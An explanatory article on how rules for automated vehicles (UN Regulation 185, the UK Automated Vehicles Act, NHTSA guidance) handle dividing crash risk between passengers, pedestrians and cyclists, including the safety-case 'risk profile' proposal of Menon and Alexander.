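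UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in roughly a month, but Regulation 185 is taking longer. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

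The new rules centre on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to go on sale. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this approach with a single numerical pass mark. Manufacturers must also monitor their cars after sale, record safety data and submit to audits of how they manage safety. Bennett Jones adds that the cars cannot rely on systems that modify themselves by learning in real time. This should make a car's priorities easier to check, because a test of the software stays valid until the next update.

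Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* summarises the car's duties, which include avoiding collisions and mitigating risks from the system's limitations or failures. Engineers need some measure of severity to mitigate a risk. If a car can't stop in time and has to hit either a van at 40 km/h or a cyclist at 15 km/h, it can't pick the less harmful crash without an estimate of the injuries in each. Engineers could use a harm score like the Munich planner's to make that estimate.

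The UN experts have also argued about who counts as a road user. In May 2026 a representative of Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*. Other experts noted that the draft already listed animal behaviours among the things a car might have to handle, and some asked whether cars would have to respond to insects. They agreed to explore the proposal further in July. The definition matters because a duty not to endanger other road users does not protect anything the definition excludes.

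Guidance on applying the rules followed in the autumn. A working party submitted it on 13 November 2026 for the forum's session of 16–20 November, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The guidance covers the evidence manufacturers should provide, the structure of safety cases and monitoring after cars go on sale.

### Britain and the United States

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally, and defines "safely" as "to an acceptably safe standard". To decide what is acceptable, officials must consider a statement of safety principles that the transport secretary prepares after consulting businesses, road users and road-safety groups. The principles must aim to make the vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer overall than they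 would be without the vehicles.

The Act doesn't specify how to divide the remaining risk. The aim of safer roads overall, like the EU's definition of unreasonable risk, is compatible with more danger for one group if others gain enough. A minister could use the statement to set limits for each group, and it would be a natural place to declare a weighting for public debate.

The US government asks for less. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and the guidance on automated driving from NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, is voluntary. In the 2016 version, NHTSA asked companies to consider ethics and to resolve conflicts between safety, mobility and legality openly, with input from vulnerable road users and others. It dropped the topic from the 2017 version.

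NHTSA is now updating the guidance, and the public can comment until 31 July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists potential chapters, including ones on safety cases, work zones, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. None is specifically about how a car should divide risk between people, though the chapter on safety cases could cover it.

### Which human driver?

Under the UN rules, a car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This standard is attractive to legislators because most people already accept the risk that careful drivers impose, and nobody has to agree on a price for a life. It is also stricter than a comparison with all drivers, some of whom are drunk, distracted or asleep.

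An earlier UN regulation, No. 157 on automated lane keeping, used two mathematical models to define how a competent and careful human driver behaves. Testers run the models and the car's software through the same simulated situations, such as a vehicle ahead braking unexpectedly, and compare the results. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) examined how competent and careful the two models are in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*.

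The numbers in such a model determine whom a car is expected to save. Suppose the model driver travels at 50 km/h and brakes at 7 m/s². The driver stops in about 28 metres with a reaction time of one second, and in about 35 metres with 1.5 seconds. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, only the driver with the shorter reaction time stops before hitting them. A regulator who chose 1.5 seconds would excuse a car for hitting that pedestrian. This seemingly technical estimate of human reactions therefore also sets how much protection pedestrians can expect.

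The UN guidance may leave much of this to manufacturers. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises wording the UK proposed in May 2026, under which manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the human standard. They could compare the car with a reference driver or examine its behaviour. The document also describes a fuller proposal, which favours no approach, allows for differences between countries and calls for "appropriate selection, processing and interpretation" of data about human drivers.

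Whoever selects the data must decide which drivers are careful, much as engineers do when they remove close passes from a car's training data. Even careful drivers have never said how they weigh a cyclist's safety against a few seconds of delay. Under the law, a machine's approval therefore depends partly on this unstated weighting, after a manufacturer has decided which parts of it to keep.

The comparison also does little to limit a company once its cars are much safer than people. Waymo's cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 93. If the company made its cars faster and the number doubled to 14, they would still have 85 per cent fewer than human drivers. The real margin is smaller, because the 93 is for human drivers in general and careful drivers would have fewer crashes. But within that margin, the company could make pedestrians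 less safe to save passengers time and still meet the benchmark.

### Writing the trade-off into the safety case

A safety case could include the trade-off. Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, start from the British requirement to reduce a system's risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable. Several designs can meet this requirement while dividing the risk differently. A company that picks one may be choosing whether passengers or pedestrians bear more of the risk, but engineers have had no standard way to record the ethical reasons for such a choice.

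Menon and Alexander want companies to describe the choice in a "risk profile". They give two examples from earlier work. Under fairness in improvement, engineers try to reduce every risk by the same amount. Under fairness in outcome, they try to bring every risk to the same level. Suppose that a company can prevent four deaths per billion trips, and that it can divide the improvement between two groups as it likes (the numbers are invented):

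| Deaths per billion trips | Cyclists | Car occupants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Fairness in improvement | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Fairness in outcome | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The two designs are equally safe overall, but the second prevents two more deaths among cyclists and two fewer among car occupants. This difference would not appear in a safety case that gave only the total.

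The profile would also record who faces each risk, what causes it, and where and when the harm would happen. A car that blocks a junction, for example, might harm a patient in an ambulance several streets away. The company would then turn the profile into design requirements, test whether the car meets them and, after the car goes on sale, watch for behaviour that conflicts with them. Menon and Alexander think companies are obliged to tell the public about such trade-offs, so both passengers and pedestrians should know if a car puts passengers first.

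The method does not specify which principles a company must adopt, so a company could openly favour its passengers and prove that its cars do the same. Menon and Alexander partly guard against this by requiring the principles to respect human rights law and what the public could reasonably expect. The EU's clause on people outside the car is a firmer safeguard, and disclosure works better with such limits than without them.

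Publishing a risk profile would probably also fail to produce the informed consent that Menon and Alexander want. A passenger who dislikes the profile can take a taxi with a human driver, but a cyclist can't choose which cars to share the road with. Menon and Alexander acknowledge that nobody has explicitly consented to the risk from human drivers either. Publication would at least let cyclists complain to a regulator about the profile, which they can't easily do about the private habits of millions of drivers.

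Companies have a more practical reason to resist, since a jury could see the written trade-off, and mock jurors have punished carmakers for this kind of analysis. A company might respond with a profile too vague to commit it to anything, such as a promise to treat all road users fairly. Menon and Alexander ask for enough detail to settle conflicts between principles, but a regulator would have to enforce this requirement.

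Engineers can't easily trace a principle through an end-to-end network to a particular manoeuvre. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN experts consider whether such systems need their own requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan was concerned, among other things, that the systems' decisions are opaque and that the cause of an accident is hard to find.

A company can still compare its stated profile with how the car behaves. The European Commission has presented research on warning signs of crashes, based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. If companies reported similar measures separately for cyclists, pedestrians and other vehicles, regulators could see whether one group was having more close calls than the profile implied.

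Menon and Alexander had not yet tried the method on a working system and left a fuller catalogue of risk profiles to later research. But manufacturers will have to write a safety case under the UN rules anyway, so a regulator could ask them to include a risk profile. If the profile went only to the regulator, its experts might catch a mistake like the one in GM's 1973 memo before anyone was hurt, but cyclists would not know what trade-off the company had made.
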